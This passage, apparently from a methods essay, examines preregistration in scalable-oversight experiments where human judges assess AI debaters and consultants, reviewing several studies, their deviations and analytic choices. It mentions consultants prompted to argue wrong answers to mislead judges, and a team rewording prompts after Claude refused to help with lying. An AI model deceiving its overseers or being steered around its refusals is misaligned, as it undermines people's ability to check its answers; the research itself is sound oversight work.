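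The judge's prompt also affected the results. The original prompt encouraged scepticism, which led judges to reject many correct solutions. With a simpler prompt, debate's lead in the larger Qwen pairing shrank but remained significant. Part of the original lead had come from an unusually poor result for consultancy. Instructions to human judges could have the same effect, so the team should register those word for word too.

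### When the model changes or disappears

Horton noted in 2023 that AI companies have no obligation to keep a particular model available. The GPT-3 models he used are now obsolete, and the later version of his paper repeats the experiments with newer ones. He also observed that no laboratory can promise the same human participants for a replication. That is a fair response to concerns about repeating a finished study, but it doesn't help a team whose model becomes unavailable halfway through the sessions.

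Changing the model does the most harm if the two formats run at different times. Suppose judges are right 75% of the time with the old model and 85% with the new one, whatever the format. The team completes 100 debates and 50 consultancies before the change, then 50 debates and 100 consultancies after it. Overall accuracy is then 78% for debate and 82% for consultancy, although the formats work equally well. If each judge takes part in both formats in random order, as in the Petersen study, a change affects both about equally.

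Providers may also alter a model without changing its name, and a model's answers can vary from day to day even without an update, as happened in Recchia and colleagues' study. Vaccaro therefore recommends archiving all inputs and outputs. The team can also run a fixed set of test questions every week to check whether the model's answers have shifted. Generating all transcripts beforehand avoids the problem. For live sessions, the safest choice is an open-weight model, which the team can download and run itself, though the strongest models are often unavailable in this form.

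If a provider withdraws the model anyway, the team can stop early, switch to a replacement or start again. Stopping early reduces statistical power but, like stopping on a fixed date, does not raise the false positive rate. Switching keeps the sample size but changes what the study is about, so the team should report the results for each model separately as well as together. All three options are defensible, so the team should choose one before seeing any results.

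### A sample clause

The Petersen team could add the following:

> The same AI model will play both debaters and the consultant. Appendix A gives its exact version, the sampling settings, all prompts and the instructions to judges. We will change none of these after registration. Sessions are live and last up to five rounds. In both formats, judges may ask one question per round and stop after any round. We will use the first argument the model produces. If it is too long or does not defend the assigned answer, we will ask again up to three times, then show the judge the last attempt as it stands. We will report how often this happens in each format. A script drew the 45 questions in Appendix B at random from the eligible stories, one question per story. We will not remove any of them from the primary analysis. We plan 20 sessions per question: ten debates and ten consultancies, with the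 consultant defending each answer in five of the consultancies. Before registering, we tried two models, four versions of the debate prompts and four of the consultancy prompt on 30 other stories, with a language model as judge. We chose the model and prompts that led to the fewest refusals and overlong arguments. Appendix C reports judge accuracy in both formats for every version we tried. Our hypothesis concerns the registered model, prompts and kind of question, and we will not claim that the result holds for others. We will save every input and output with the date and the version name reported by the provider. Each Monday we will ask the model the 50 test questions in Appendix D, and we will publish its answers. If the provider withdraws or replaces the model, we will stop all sessions. If at least 30 judges have finished, we will analyse the data as planned. If not, we will start again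 with 45 new judges and the replacement model named in Appendix A, extend the deadline by three months, and report the earlier sessions separately. We will make this decision without comparing the formats.

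## Two preregistered oversight studies, from plan to result

Recchia and colleagues registered two oversight experiments on the Open Science Framework, ran both, and listed where they had departed from the plans. In each experiment, people answered hard two-option questions with access to a model that was right 75% of the time, and some received extra help. The registered main tests found no benefit from the extra help in either experiment, but the same data could have supported several other conclusions.

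### A plan with eight hypotheses

Bowman and colleagues had found that people who chatted with an unreliable model did better than the model alone and better than they did unaided. The first experiment tested whether this would still happen on questions people knew very little about. The 192 participants, recruited on Prolific, each answered four questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The team had asked the model, GPT-3.5, every question beforehand, and gave each participant three questions it had answered correctly and one it had not. Participants knew only that the model was right most of the time.

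For each question, participants stated their probabilities, questioned the model without searching the web, and then stated their probabilities again. In a two-by-two design, half the participants first read an argument from the model for each answer, which amounts to a one-round debate. Separately, half knew about a £6 bonus they would earn if GPT-3.5 became at least ten points more accurate on similar questions by imitating their questioning. Nobody earned the bonus, and knowing about it had no significant effect.

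The registered rules excluded anyone who averaged less than two minutes per question or got more than three comprehension questions wrong. The team recruited replacements until it reached the planned sample size. Registering these rules prevented the team from picking a convenient cut-off later, but the rules could still affect the groups differently. People with two extra arguments to read take longer, so a careless participant in that group was less likely to fall below two minutes. That group also had an extra comprehension question about the arguments, which gave its members one more chance to answer wrongly. The first effect would reduce exclusions in that group and the second would increase them. Both may be small, since participants spent a median of about seven minutes per question.

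| Hypothesis | Result | Supported |
|---|---|---|
| 1. After the chat, people give the right answer a higher probability | 52% to 75% (p < 0.001) | Yes |
| 2. After the chat, people are more accurate | 56% to 69% (p < 0.001) | Yes |
| 3. People with the model are more accurate than the model alone | 71% against 75% (p = 0.007, in the wrong direction) | No |
| 4. People move towards the model's answer | 53% to 81% (p < 0.001) | Yes |
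| 5. People move less towards it when it is wrong | 0.80 against 1.51 in log-odds (p = 0.02) | Yes |
| 6. The two arguments increase the gain in probability | p = 0.38 | No |
| 7. The two arguments increase the gain in accuracy | p = 0.43 | No |
| 8. The two arguments help people follow the model more selectively | p = 0.48 | No |

The before-and-after figures are estimates from regression models, which is why final accuracy is 69% in one row and 71% in the next. Four of the eight predictions held, all of them about the effect of talking to the model at all. The three predictions about the arguments failed, and they were the only ones that compared two protocols.

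The third result is less certain than its p-value suggests. In this experiment, the team counted a participant's final answer of 50% (undecided) as wrong, while the model always had to choose an answer. If participants were undecided on 8% of the questions, giving half credit for those would raise their accuracy from 71% to 75% and close the gap with the model. The hypothesis would still have failed, because it required people to beat the model.

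### Repairing the analysis plan

The registration specified mixed models for most of these tests, but the specification contained an error. It nested participants within protocols as random effects, which gives each protocol its own random effect. Nearly all the models already included protocol as a fixed effect to estimate the difference between protocols, so two terms would have modeled the same difference between two groups. The team used separate random effects for participant and question instead, and found that this did not meaningfully change any result.

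The planned models were also too complex for the data. They included question topic, knowledge of the bonus and two reasoning scores, plus random effects for 192 participants and 192 questions. But each participant answered only four questions, and only about four participants answered each question. The models for hypotheses 2 and 7 failed to converge, and those for hypotheses 1 and 6 produced singular fits. The team therefore also ran simpler regressions that omit these extra terms and treat all answers as independent.

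Choosing a simpler model after the planned one has failed allows analytic flexibility. Here the team reported both versions, so readers can check the choice, and both led to the same verdict wherever the full model produced a result. The verdicts on hypotheses 2 and 7 depend on the simpler model alone. That model ignores the similarity between one person's answers, so the p-value of 0.43 for hypothesis 7 would probably have been even higher if the full model had worked.

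The team also changed its recruitment. It had hoped to use people who had already taken a reasoning test and had no professional experience in law or medicine. Too few of them came back, so after a 20-person pilot the team admitted other Prolific users in the UK, which the registration allowed as a fallback. These participants took the reasoning tests at the end of the session, so the full models adjusted for scores measured after people had read the arguments or gone without them. In principle, the arguments could have affected those scores, but reading two arguments about contract law is unlikely to change anyone's numeracy.

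### Higher accuracy, worse probabilities

People who read both arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, but their Brier score (lower is better) was worse, at 0.376 compared with 0.329 (p = 0.006). The registration listed analyses of calibration, the match between people's stated confidence and how often they are right, only as secondary. A team that chose its main measure after seeing the results could have reported either no effect on accuracy or significantly worse probability estimates.

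The Brier score has two forms. One squares the error on a single answer, so someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The other adds the squared errors on both answers, which doubles every score. The figures of 0.376 and 0.329 are almost certainly doubled, because on the single-answer scale both groups would have done worse than people who always said 50%. Even someone who claims certainty on every question and is right on 73% of them scores only 0.27 on that scale. Halving the two figures gives single-answer scores of about 0.19 and 0.16.

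The group without arguments probably had better Brier scores because it trusted the model more. Two people who always side with a model that is right 75% of the time are equally accurate. But if one gives the model's answer a probability of 85% and the other 60%, the more confident person scores slightly better on the doubled scale, 0.40 against 0.42. If the model were right only half the time, the more confident person would score much worse, 0.75 against 0.52. The team gives much the same explanation and warns that the difference may not recur with another model. The Brier result is therefore weak evidence about whether the arguments helped people think.

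### The favourable result was exploratory

On the questions that GPT-3.5 had got wrong, people who had seen both arguments were significantly more accurate than those who had not (p < 0.001), though this analysis was exploratory. This is the experiment's most attractive result for oversight, since a judge is there to catch a model's mistakes.

The closest registered test, for hypothesis 8, was whether the arguments would help people follow the model when it was right and resist it when it was wrong. They did not, but averaged over all questions, people who had seen the arguments moved less towards the model's answer (1.07 against 1.60 in log-odds). The arguments may simply have made people warier of the model. Wariness helps when the model is wrong and should reduce accuracy when it is right, though the team found no such reduction.

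Each participant had only one question of this kind. Of the 192 answers, 72 were correct, including the 20 cases in which the model changed sides and argued for the right answer. In another 40, participants got the model to contradict itself, worked out the answer by probing it in different ways, or both. Of the remaining 12 correct answers, four came from participants who seem to have entered the opposite of what they meant, and six came from participants who had learned nothing useful.

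The exploratory result is plausible because Kenton and colleagues saw a similar pattern with model judges in open debate. To confirm it with people, a team would have to preregister accuracy on questions the model gets wrong as the primary outcome and give every participant more than one of those questions.

### A shorter plan

For the second experiment, Recchia and colleagues cut the eight hypotheses to three, partly to reduce the risk of false positives, and changed the task. The participants were 106 freelancers from the hiring platform Upwork who had completed a miniature version of the task and whom the team considered punctual and committed. The team selected them before assigning them to groups, so the selection could not favour either group. However, the team allowed substitutes, and at least one participant passed the work to someone else.

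Over several weeks, participants answered 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban translation. They gave a probability, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, gave a second probability, researched the question online for about 20 minutes, and gave a final one. The intervention group also received six research questions written by GPT-4. One item concerned the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". GPT-4 chose the sentence with *klaku* over the one with *krixa*, and its first suggestion was to look up exactly what *klaku* means.

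The team predicted that the research questions would increase the number of correct answers, the final log-odds of the correct answer, and the gain in those log-odds since the first judgment. They planned to test each prediction with a two-sided t-test comparing participants' averages. None of the differences was significant, and all three were in the opposite direction from the predictions.

| Measure | All 106 participants | First wave (67) | Second wave (39) |
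|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, with research questions / without | 73% / 74% (p = 0.19) | 72% / 74% (p = 0.027) | 75% / 74% (p = 0.54) |
| Final log-odds of the correct answer | 1.15 / 1.31 (p = 0.13) | 1.05 / 1.33 (p = 0.029) | 1.32 / 1.27 (p = 0.83) |
| Gain in log-odds | 1.00 / 1.17 (p = 0.09) | 0.92 / 1.19 (p = 0.018) | 1.15 / 1.13 (p = 0.87) |

The null result on accuracy suggests that a benefit large enough to matter is unlikely on these questions. The team had planned for 90% power to detect an improvement of four questions out of 48, or about eight percentage points. Participants' scores varied so little that the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly three points of harm to less than one point of benefit. The small variation may mean that participants mostly agreed with GPT-4, since anyone who always did so would have scored exactly 75%, and most people finished close to that.

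In the registered secondary analysis, a mixed model, people with the research questions improved significantly less than people without them (p = 0.010). The effect was almost the same size as in the t-test of the gain (0.16 against 0.17 in log-odds), but the t-test estimate was more uncertain, with p = 0.09.

On that point the t-test is more trustworthy. The mixed model allowed some people to do better than others overall but assumed that research affected everyone in a group equally, apart from random noise. If that were true, participants' average gains would have had a standard deviation of about 0.3, but it was 0.46 in one group and 0.51 in the other. The model treated each person's 48 gains as independent and so underestimated the uncertainty. Including a random effect of research for each participant would have addressed this, and the Petersen plan includes a similar term, a random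 effect of format for each judge. The registered model therefore adds little evidence that the research questions did harm.

### What changed between the waves

For logistical reasons, the team had registered a plan to recruit participants in two waves, 70 and then 36. Three people dropped out of the first wave, so the team increased the second to 39. Dissatisfied with its instructions and incentives, the team then made several unplanned changes.

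In the first wave, participants received $17.50 per question, or $840 in total, plus $100 if they summarised their reasoning. In the second, the team made the summaries compulsory and dropped the $100 payment. Participants instead received $20 for studying the guidelines and $15 for each correct answer, which would have been worth around $500 to a typical participant. The team acknowledges that the new payment scheme deviated from the registration.

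The instructions also changed between waves. First-wave participants who finished early had to spend the rest of their 20 minutes checking claims in GPT-4's answer. In the second wave, they could stop when they felt more research would not help, or carry on for longer, though few did. Second-wave participants also started the timer only after reading everything. In the first wave, people started it before opening the question, so reading the six research questions used up research time. Part of the harm in the first wave may therefore have come from lost time rather than from the research questions themselves.

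If the team had planned for only 67 participants, it would have reported significant harm on all three registered measures. But the three p-values are much weaker evidence than three independent findings would be, because they summarise the same answers. A direct test of the difference between the waves gives p-values of roughly 0.07 to 0.15, depending on the measure, so the difference does not show that better pay or clearer instructions removed the harm. The team labelled the split by wave as exploratory and presented it alongside the combined results.

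### The finding in the title

The title, *Confirmation Bias*, refers to another exploratory result. Participants in both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their online research, even when the answer was wrong. One participant wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

Confirmation bias is a reasonable explanation, particularly as several participants said they had accepted GPT-4's answer because they found nothing against it. Their research did have some value, since they moved less towards GPT-4 when it was wrong than when it was right. But the experiment did not randomly assign some participants to research the questions before seeing the answer, so it is hard to separate bias from the difficulty of the material. A layperson who looks up a subtle point of evidence law may find pages that seem to support the wrong answer, whatever they believed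 beforehand.

The closest comparison is an unregistered group of ten people who used web search without seeing GPT-4's answers. Their average accuracy was almost the same as the main groups', but two of them beat all 106 participants in the main experiment, and two others scored below 60%. With ten people, the average could easily be off by eight percentage points.

### Seven possible headlines

Without the registrations, the team could have written up the two experiments in very different ways:

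| Possible headline | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Chatting with AI makes people more accurate | 56% to 69%, p < 0.001 | Registered, but compares no protocols |
| Debate helps people catch an AI's mistakes | p < 0.001 where the model was wrong | Exploratory |
| Debate damages people's probability judgments | Brier score 0.376 against 0.329, p = 0.006 | Registered as secondary |
| AI research advice does not help fact-checkers | p = 0.19, 0.13 and 0.09 | Registered as primary |
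| AI research advice harms fact-checkers | p = 0.010 in the mixed model, below 0.03 on three measures in the first wave | Registered as secondary, and exploratory |
| Paying for accuracy makes AI advice safe | Harm in the first wave, none in the second | Exploratory |
| People check facts just as well without AI | 73% against 73% and 74% | Unregistered group |

Every headline is based on real results, and most would sound reasonable in an abstract. A researcher could also have written a plausible introduction for each, since earlier work gives some reason to expect both that debate helps and that advice overloads people.

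The registrations show which tests the team had committed to. For the second experiment, those are the three t-tests, so the main result is that the research questions brought no detectable benefit. The registration also shows that the team had predicted a benefit, which makes it harder to suspect them of having looked for a failure.

The registrations do not show why the research questions failed. Experts in law, medicine and language examined the 12 questions that GPT-4 had got wrong, and thought that only 39% of its suggestions, and 55% of those it had marked as high priority, would steer a non-expert towards the right answer. The experiment therefore tested rather mediocre advice, and better advice might have worked. The registrations also do not show whether anyone had compared the groups before changing the pay and instructions. If the team made these changes only because the first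 wave's work was disappointing, the changes complicate the interpretation but do not favour a particular result. Changes made in response to the results would be more serious.

### From preprint to conference paper

The 2025 preprint presents the two experiments as similar in standing. Its abstract reports no overall advantage for either form of help, then adds that showing both arguments improved accuracy where the model was wrong. The main text identifies the latter result as exploratory, but the abstract, which is all that many readers see, does not.

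Recchia and colleagues had dropped the claim by January 2026, when they presented the work at the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). The version published that March presents the second study as the main experiment and describes the first only briefly, as a "preliminary experiment". The description leaves out the first study's registration, its eight hypotheses and the Brier result, and refers readers to the longer version for details.

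It compares each group with the model instead. People without the arguments were significantly less accurate than the model (69% against 75%, p = 0.003), while people with them were not (73%, p = 0.37). Comparing the two groups directly gives a p-value of roughly 0.2, but a hurried reader could conclude from the reported figures that the arguments closed the gap. The registered test of the difference between the groups, hypothesis 7, appears only in the longer version. Recchia and colleagues correctly conclude that the experiment failed to show a benefit, but the figures they chose do not demonstrate this very well.

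The reporting of the waves has a similar weakness. The conference paper reports the harm in the first wave and its absence in the second, but only the longer version describes the changes in pay and instructions. Someone who reads only the conference paper will find the difference puzzling or put it down to chance.

In other respects the later version is more careful. In the new abstract, Recchia and colleagues limit the null results to "the simple protocols and settings tested" and add that these results provide little evidence about the promise of scalable oversight in general. They also warn that the confirmation bias they observed may not carry over to stronger protocols or to expert judges.

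## How often oversight studies have preregistered

Of four teams whose 2025 and 2026 papers on oversight experiments with people have come up so far, only Recchia and colleagues mention a registration when describing their methods. They may be an exception among teams that run such experiments.

| Study | Year | Human judges | Registration | Rule for leaving out judges or data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
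| Recchia and colleagues | 2025 | 192 and 106 | Yes, for both experiments | Minimum time and comprehension questions (first experiment) |
| Rahman and colleagues | 2025 | 68 | No statement found | Incomplete or unusually short sessions, cut-off not given |
| Jain and colleagues | 2025 | 475 in the first round, overlapping groups later | No statement found | Cap on the number of ratings counted per person |
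| Carro and colleagues | 2026 | 507 | No statement found | Failed attention check or short completion time |

The count dates from 7 October 2026 and covers published experiments in which people judged answers or arguments from an AI system under an oversight protocol. It is incomplete. It leaves out older experiments, such as those by Bowman and colleagues and by Michael and colleagues, and may miss newer ones. Where the entry is "No statement found", the team may still have registered a plan without saying so, or mentioned it only in an appendix (though Carro and colleagues' appendices contain no such statement either).

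The known preregistration rate is 25% by paper (one of four) but 8% by experiment (2 of 24). The 24 experiments with people include two by Recchia and colleagues, one by Rahman and colleagues, five by Carro and colleagues, and 16 by Jain and colleagues if each form of help counts separately. Even if the four papers were a random sample of the field, one in four would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 80%, so the count can't show whether oversight researchers register their studies more or less often than psychologists do.

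### What the other teams did instead

Before they began, Carro and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 200 judges, 20 in each of ten groups. There were two groups for each of five protocols, one of judges who started with a correct general belief about the topic and one of judges who started with an incorrect belief. This would give 81% power to detect a medium-sized interaction, in which the protocol's effect depends on the judge's starting belief. They ended up with 507 judges, and their main results come from simpler tests that compare judges' answers before and after a session. Readers can't tell whether the team chose those tests when it calculated the sample size or later.

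The team also named a primary outcome, accuracy after the session, but that doesn't settle what to compare it with. For judges who read a debate on their own, the team could have compared accuracy with guessing, accuracy in consultancy or the same judges' first answers. Only the last comparison is significant, and the abstract leads with it. A registration would have shown whether the team had chosen that comparison in advance.

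Carro and colleagues reduced the risk of false positives by correcting for multiple tests with the Holm–Bonferroni method, which raises each p-value according to how many tests belong to the same family. In debate, 19 judges switched from the wrong answer to the right one and four switched the other way, which gives a p-value of about 0.003 before correction and 0.028 after. The finding could therefore withstand some analytic flexibility, more than most of the results in earlier sections could. However, correcting for multiple tests only covers the tests a team counts, which is why Simmons and colleagues rejected it as a remedy for flexibility.

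The exclusions are harder to assess. About 690 people took part and 507 remained, a loss of roughly 27%. The attention check came after the debate or consultancy and asked about an uncontroversial aspect of its subject, so the protocol could have affected who passed. When too many judges held the same starting belief, the team used a script to remove some of them at random. Removing them is harmless in principle, since judges stated their general beliefs before the session. But each run of the script leaves a different sample, and unless the team registers the random seed, nobody can verify that it ran the script only once. The group sizes implied by the reported percentages add up to 493 judges, 14 fewer than the 507 in the abstract.

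The human judges' highest overall accuracy under any protocol, 65%, comes from groups whose members never voted together. Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate in three of the experiments, then weighted each person's vote by their stated confidence. They describe this as a reanalysis of existing data. The analysis is confirmatory if they planned it from the start, but exploratory if they thought of it after seeing that live discussion between judges did not improve accuracy. The result deserves more trust if the analysis was planned.

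Pay also differed between protocols, averaging £11.48 an hour for consultancy and £16.93 for debate. Carro and colleagues explain that they adjusted pay as they learned how long the tasks took, and to get people to join group sessions on time. Recchia and colleagues also changed their pay partway through. Because they had a registered plan, they could report the change as a deviation, and readers could look for its effects.

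A registration can help even when a team has done nothing questionable. For example, Jain and colleagues analysed only each person's first 28 ratings in the first round, first 42 in the second and first 28 in each later round. People could work for up to three hours in the second round and up to two in the others, so the cap, though it looks arbitrary, was 14 ratings per permitted hour throughout. That rule is reasonable, but a dated plan would have saved readers from having to work it out.

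Their experiments were also a good opportunity to register part of a project. In the first two rounds, the team was still looking for a confidence threshold and a form of AI help that worked. It then collected more ratings with the most successful form, the evidence display, because it had too few ratings per sentence to take a majority vote. By then it knew the threshold, the display and the comparison it wanted to make, so a one-page registration would have made the resulting gain in accuracy a confirmatory finding. Registering might also have prompted the team to recruit new raters, though it would not have removed the doubt about practice by itself.

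Rahman et al. and Carro et al. have published their data and code, so others can try different exclusions, tests and groupings. A sceptical reader may find this more useful than a vague registration. For example, Rahman et al. used GPT-4o to screen a larger set of claims against six criteria, then selected 121 of the remaining claims by hand. Anyone can now check whether their result depends on a few of those claims. But published data don't show which analysis the team did first, or which claims it would have kept if the results had been different.

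### Why teams may not register

None of the three teams gives a reason for not mentioning a registration, so any explanation is partly guesswork.

Conference deadlines are a good explanation for the lack of registered reports, because a team that has to submit by a fixed date can't wait for a journal to review its plan. Carro and colleagues' paper, for example, is an extended version of one accepted at NeurIPS, a large annual machine-learning conference. Deadlines are a weak explanation for the lack of ordinary preregistration, which needs nobody's approval. Recchia and colleagues registered their experiments and still presented them at a major AI conference.

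The effort of writing a plan doesn't explain much either. Carro and colleagues obtained approval from an ethics committee at the University of Buenos Aires, and Rahman and colleagues' study also went through ethics review. A team that applies for such approval has to describe its participants, procedure and pay beforehand. If it also does a power analysis, it has written perhaps half of a registration. It still has to specify the primary outcome, the exclusion rules and the statistical test, which takes thought but little time. That effort is small compared with the money spent on judges. In the first wave of their second experiment, Recchia and colleagues paid 67 people $840 each, more than $56,000 in total.

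Rapid change in AI models is, if anything, a reason to preregister, though it may also make researchers feel that a plan isn't worth writing. Jain and colleagues call the benefit of combining people and AI a moving target because both the models and the raters improve, and they conclude that researchers need procedures they can repeat as models change. A team that expects to repeat an experiment with next year's model needs an exact record of what it did this year, and it can reuse most of the plan.

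The most convincing reason for not preregistering is that much of this work is exploratory. Carro and colleagues ran five experiments with people and over 40 with language models as judges, varying the number of judges, their diversity and how they reached a decision. Jain and colleagues compared nine forms of help with no help at all. Teams at this stage are looking for something that works, so a plan with a single hypothesis would not suit them. They could still register that the study is exploratory, along with its exclusion rules and stopping date, but they would gain less.

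Exploratory results become a problem when papers report them as tests. Carro and colleagues call their findings on groups of judges preliminary, but only in the limitations section. The abstract gives the accuracy of weighted voting with its p-value and no such warning, so someone who reads only the abstract will take it for a test of a prediction.

Habit probably also discourages preregistration. Carro and colleagues analysed 507 judgments by people and more than 75,000 by language models. Researchers who can repeat nearly everything in a paper overnight have little reason to plan each run in advance, and they may not plan the human part either, even though it is harder to repeat. Reviewers could change this by asking every team with human judges whether it had registered a plan. If they don't ask, a team that registers takes on a constraint and gets little credit.

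### Null results that became public

The lack of registrations would matter less if oversight researchers published their negative results anyway, and some do. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues published two papers on short debates about hard reading-comprehension questions from QuALITY. *Single-turn debate does not help humans answer hard reading-comprehension questions* was followed by a paper with nearly the same title on two-turn debates. Both appeared at workshops held alongside larger conferences.

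These null results have been useful. Michael and colleagues later found that debate beat consultancy when the debaters had a text that the judge could not see. Without Parrish and colleagues' papers, it would be easier to conclude from this that debate helps with reading questions in general. Carro and colleagues cite the earlier and later findings to show that the evidence on debate is mixed. Jain and colleagues also describe the evidence as mixed. One of their examples is CriticGPT, an OpenAI system that finds errors in code. It did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than it did alone.

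A team at New York University publicly reported a different kind of failure. It wanted to test debate with a wider gap in ability than hidden stories provide, so it showed a piece of code to people who could not program and asked them which of two outputs it would produce. Either two AI models argued for different outputs (a debate) or a single consultant argued for one of them (a consultancy), and the judges could search the web. In each of two pilots, five judges took part in ten debates and ten consultancies, all about the same four questions. For the second pilot, the team used harder questions and replaced a version of GPT-4 with Claude 3 Opus.

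The team then abandoned the project in that form. The models were not good enough at arguing for wrong answers on the easy questions, and they made too many mistakes on both sides on the harder ones. Claude also refused to help if the prompt suggested lying, so the team had to remove every explicit instruction to mislead the judge. Judges did so well in consultancy that the team considered the set-up invalid, since a consultant that can't fool judges is a poor stand-in for a superhuman system that might. The team therefore did not regard the outcome as evidence against debate.

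This interpretation is reasonable, particularly as 20 sessions per pilot were too few to show much. If judges had been right in nine out of ten consultancies, for example, their true accuracy could have been anywhere from about 56% to almost 100%, even if the sessions had been independent. But any team that hopes debate will win could make the same argument, counting a poor result for consultancy as a win for debate and dismissing a good one because the consultant was too weak.

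A team can prevent this by preregistering its criteria for a valid set-up, such as dishonest consultants fooling judges at least 30% of the time. It should check these criteria in separate pilot sessions, because checking them in the main experiment would create a new bias. Suppose judges do equally well in debate and consultancy, but the team keeps only the experiments in which consultancy accuracy was low. Some of those low figures will be due to chance, so debate will seem to have an advantage.

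Public null results show that publication bias in this field is not total, but they don't show how many null results remain unpublished. Without public registrations to search, readers learn of an abandoned project only if the team describes it, as the New York group did in a forum post.

The four papers' results are weak evidence of bias, because the teams tested different things. Recchia and colleagues registered their main tests and found no benefit from adding arguments or research questions to help from a model that was usually right. Rahman and colleagues and Carro and colleagues mention no registration and report benefits from debate. This contrast resembles what Scheel and colleagues found in psychology, where registered reports supported their hypotheses far less often than ordinary articles. But the two debate teams compared debate with consultants who were wrong half the time,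 and debate should outperform such consultants more easily, with or without a registration. Jain and colleagues also mention no registration, but they reported that showing raters two opposing AI arguments did not make them more accurate.

### A registry for AI safety experiments

In *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, Scher considers a remedy in which researchers would submit their plans to a database before running an experiment. Ideally, the database would be linked to a journal that guaranteed publication of the results, including negative ones. Researchers could then see what others had tried and avoid repeating it. Scher also expects automated researchers to read thousands of studies to forecast how AI systems will behave, and these forecasts would be better if failed experiments were included.

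Scher's objections to the idea are mostly practical:

- A failed experiment tells others almost nothing if they doubt that the team was competent, so someone would have to review the entries, and the people best able to do this may have better uses for their time.
- Some safety research is private and would never appear in the database.
- Plans for dangerous research could attract attention, and if the database left them out, the gaps might point to them. Researchers who registered a plan and then withheld the results for safety reasons could also give something away.
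- The database would need many researchers to take part, and they might not want to spend time writing up failures for a venue that their colleagues don't respect.
- Seeing one another's plans could lead researchers to make similar bets, though it could also stop them from all trying the same bad idea.

Scher concludes that the database "doesn't seem like a very good idea", given its costs and chances of success. As cheaper alternatives, Scher suggests that well-known researchers could speak up for publishing negative results, and that funders could offer small grants for writing them up.

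This is probably right for AI safety research as a whole, but the objections carry less weight for experiments with human judges. These experiments are fewer and more expensive, so reviewing their plans would take less time and save more money. Most also involve little dangerous information, although a study of which false arguments fool people best might be an exception. A team that only wants a dated plan doesn't need a new database, because it can use the Open Science Framework, as Recchia and colleagues did. But the Open Science Framework can't offer the other half of Scher's proposal, a promise to publish the results.

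The concern about competence also applies to human experiments, as the code debates illustrate. Their failure is informative because the team described the prompts, the models and why the arguments were poor. Anyone planning a similar study can learn that they need a model that can and will argue for wrong answers. A database entry stating only that debate had shown no advantage in two pilots would have misled readers, who would have taken it as evidence about debate.

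### Journals and the life of a model

A new peer-reviewed journal for AI alignment, announced in 2026, could in principle make such a promise. Its organisers want to pay and name reviewers, and to publish each article with a reviewer's summary of its contribution and caveats. They also intend to use language models to flag errors that can be checked. These models would be suitable for comparing an article with its registration, which reviewers rarely have time to do.

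The announcement did not include registered reports. When a reader asked whether the journal would accept papers on the basis of their experimental design, one of the organisers said this was probably a low priority but left the decision to the future editorial board. The organiser expected publication bias to be less of a problem in the journal's field than in experimental psychology or economics, and compared the idea to preregistering papers in numerical mathematics. The journal also does not yet plan to publish replications, because the organisers want to keep its scope narrow at first.

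The comparison with mathematics is fair for most of what the journal wants to publish, since it will start with conceptual and theoretical work. However, its scope also includes scalable oversight and experiments that inform the theory. An experiment with 45 human judges, a leaderboard and an attention check is experimental psychology regardless of what the judges read, and there is no reason to expect less publication bias in it than in other experimental psychology. The organiser invited evidence that alignment research has a serious problem with publication bias. The most direct evidence would be a list of registered but unpublished studies, which can't exist until more teams register.

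Slow review is a more serious obstacle to registered reports in this field. Suppose the Petersen team needs four months for its sessions and has chosen a model that the provider will withdraw in nine months. If a journal reviews the plan in one month, the team finishes in month five, but if the review takes six months, the team is only three months into its sessions when the model is withdrawn. The alignment journal's organisers hope eventually to get from submission to publication in about a month, which would be fast enough, but they don't expect to achieve this at the start.

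A team could also submit a plan that replaces the model's version name with a rule for choosing the model, such as "the strongest model from this provider that is available on the day of acceptance and argues for the assigned answer in at least 95% of test runs". The reviewers would assess the rule, the hypotheses and the analysis. Once the journal accepted the plan, the team would apply the rule, file a dated record of the exact version and prompts, and begin its sessions.

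The test runs matter because prompts written for one model may not work with another, as the New York team found when it moved from GPT-4 to Claude. The plan should let the team revise its prompts to stop refusals, but not to change which format wins. To enforce this, it can limit the test runs to checking refusals and argument length, without judges. If no available model passes, the team would report this to the journal and wait. Waiting would be frustrating, but it would cost far less than paying 45 judges for an experiment with a consultant that can't lie.
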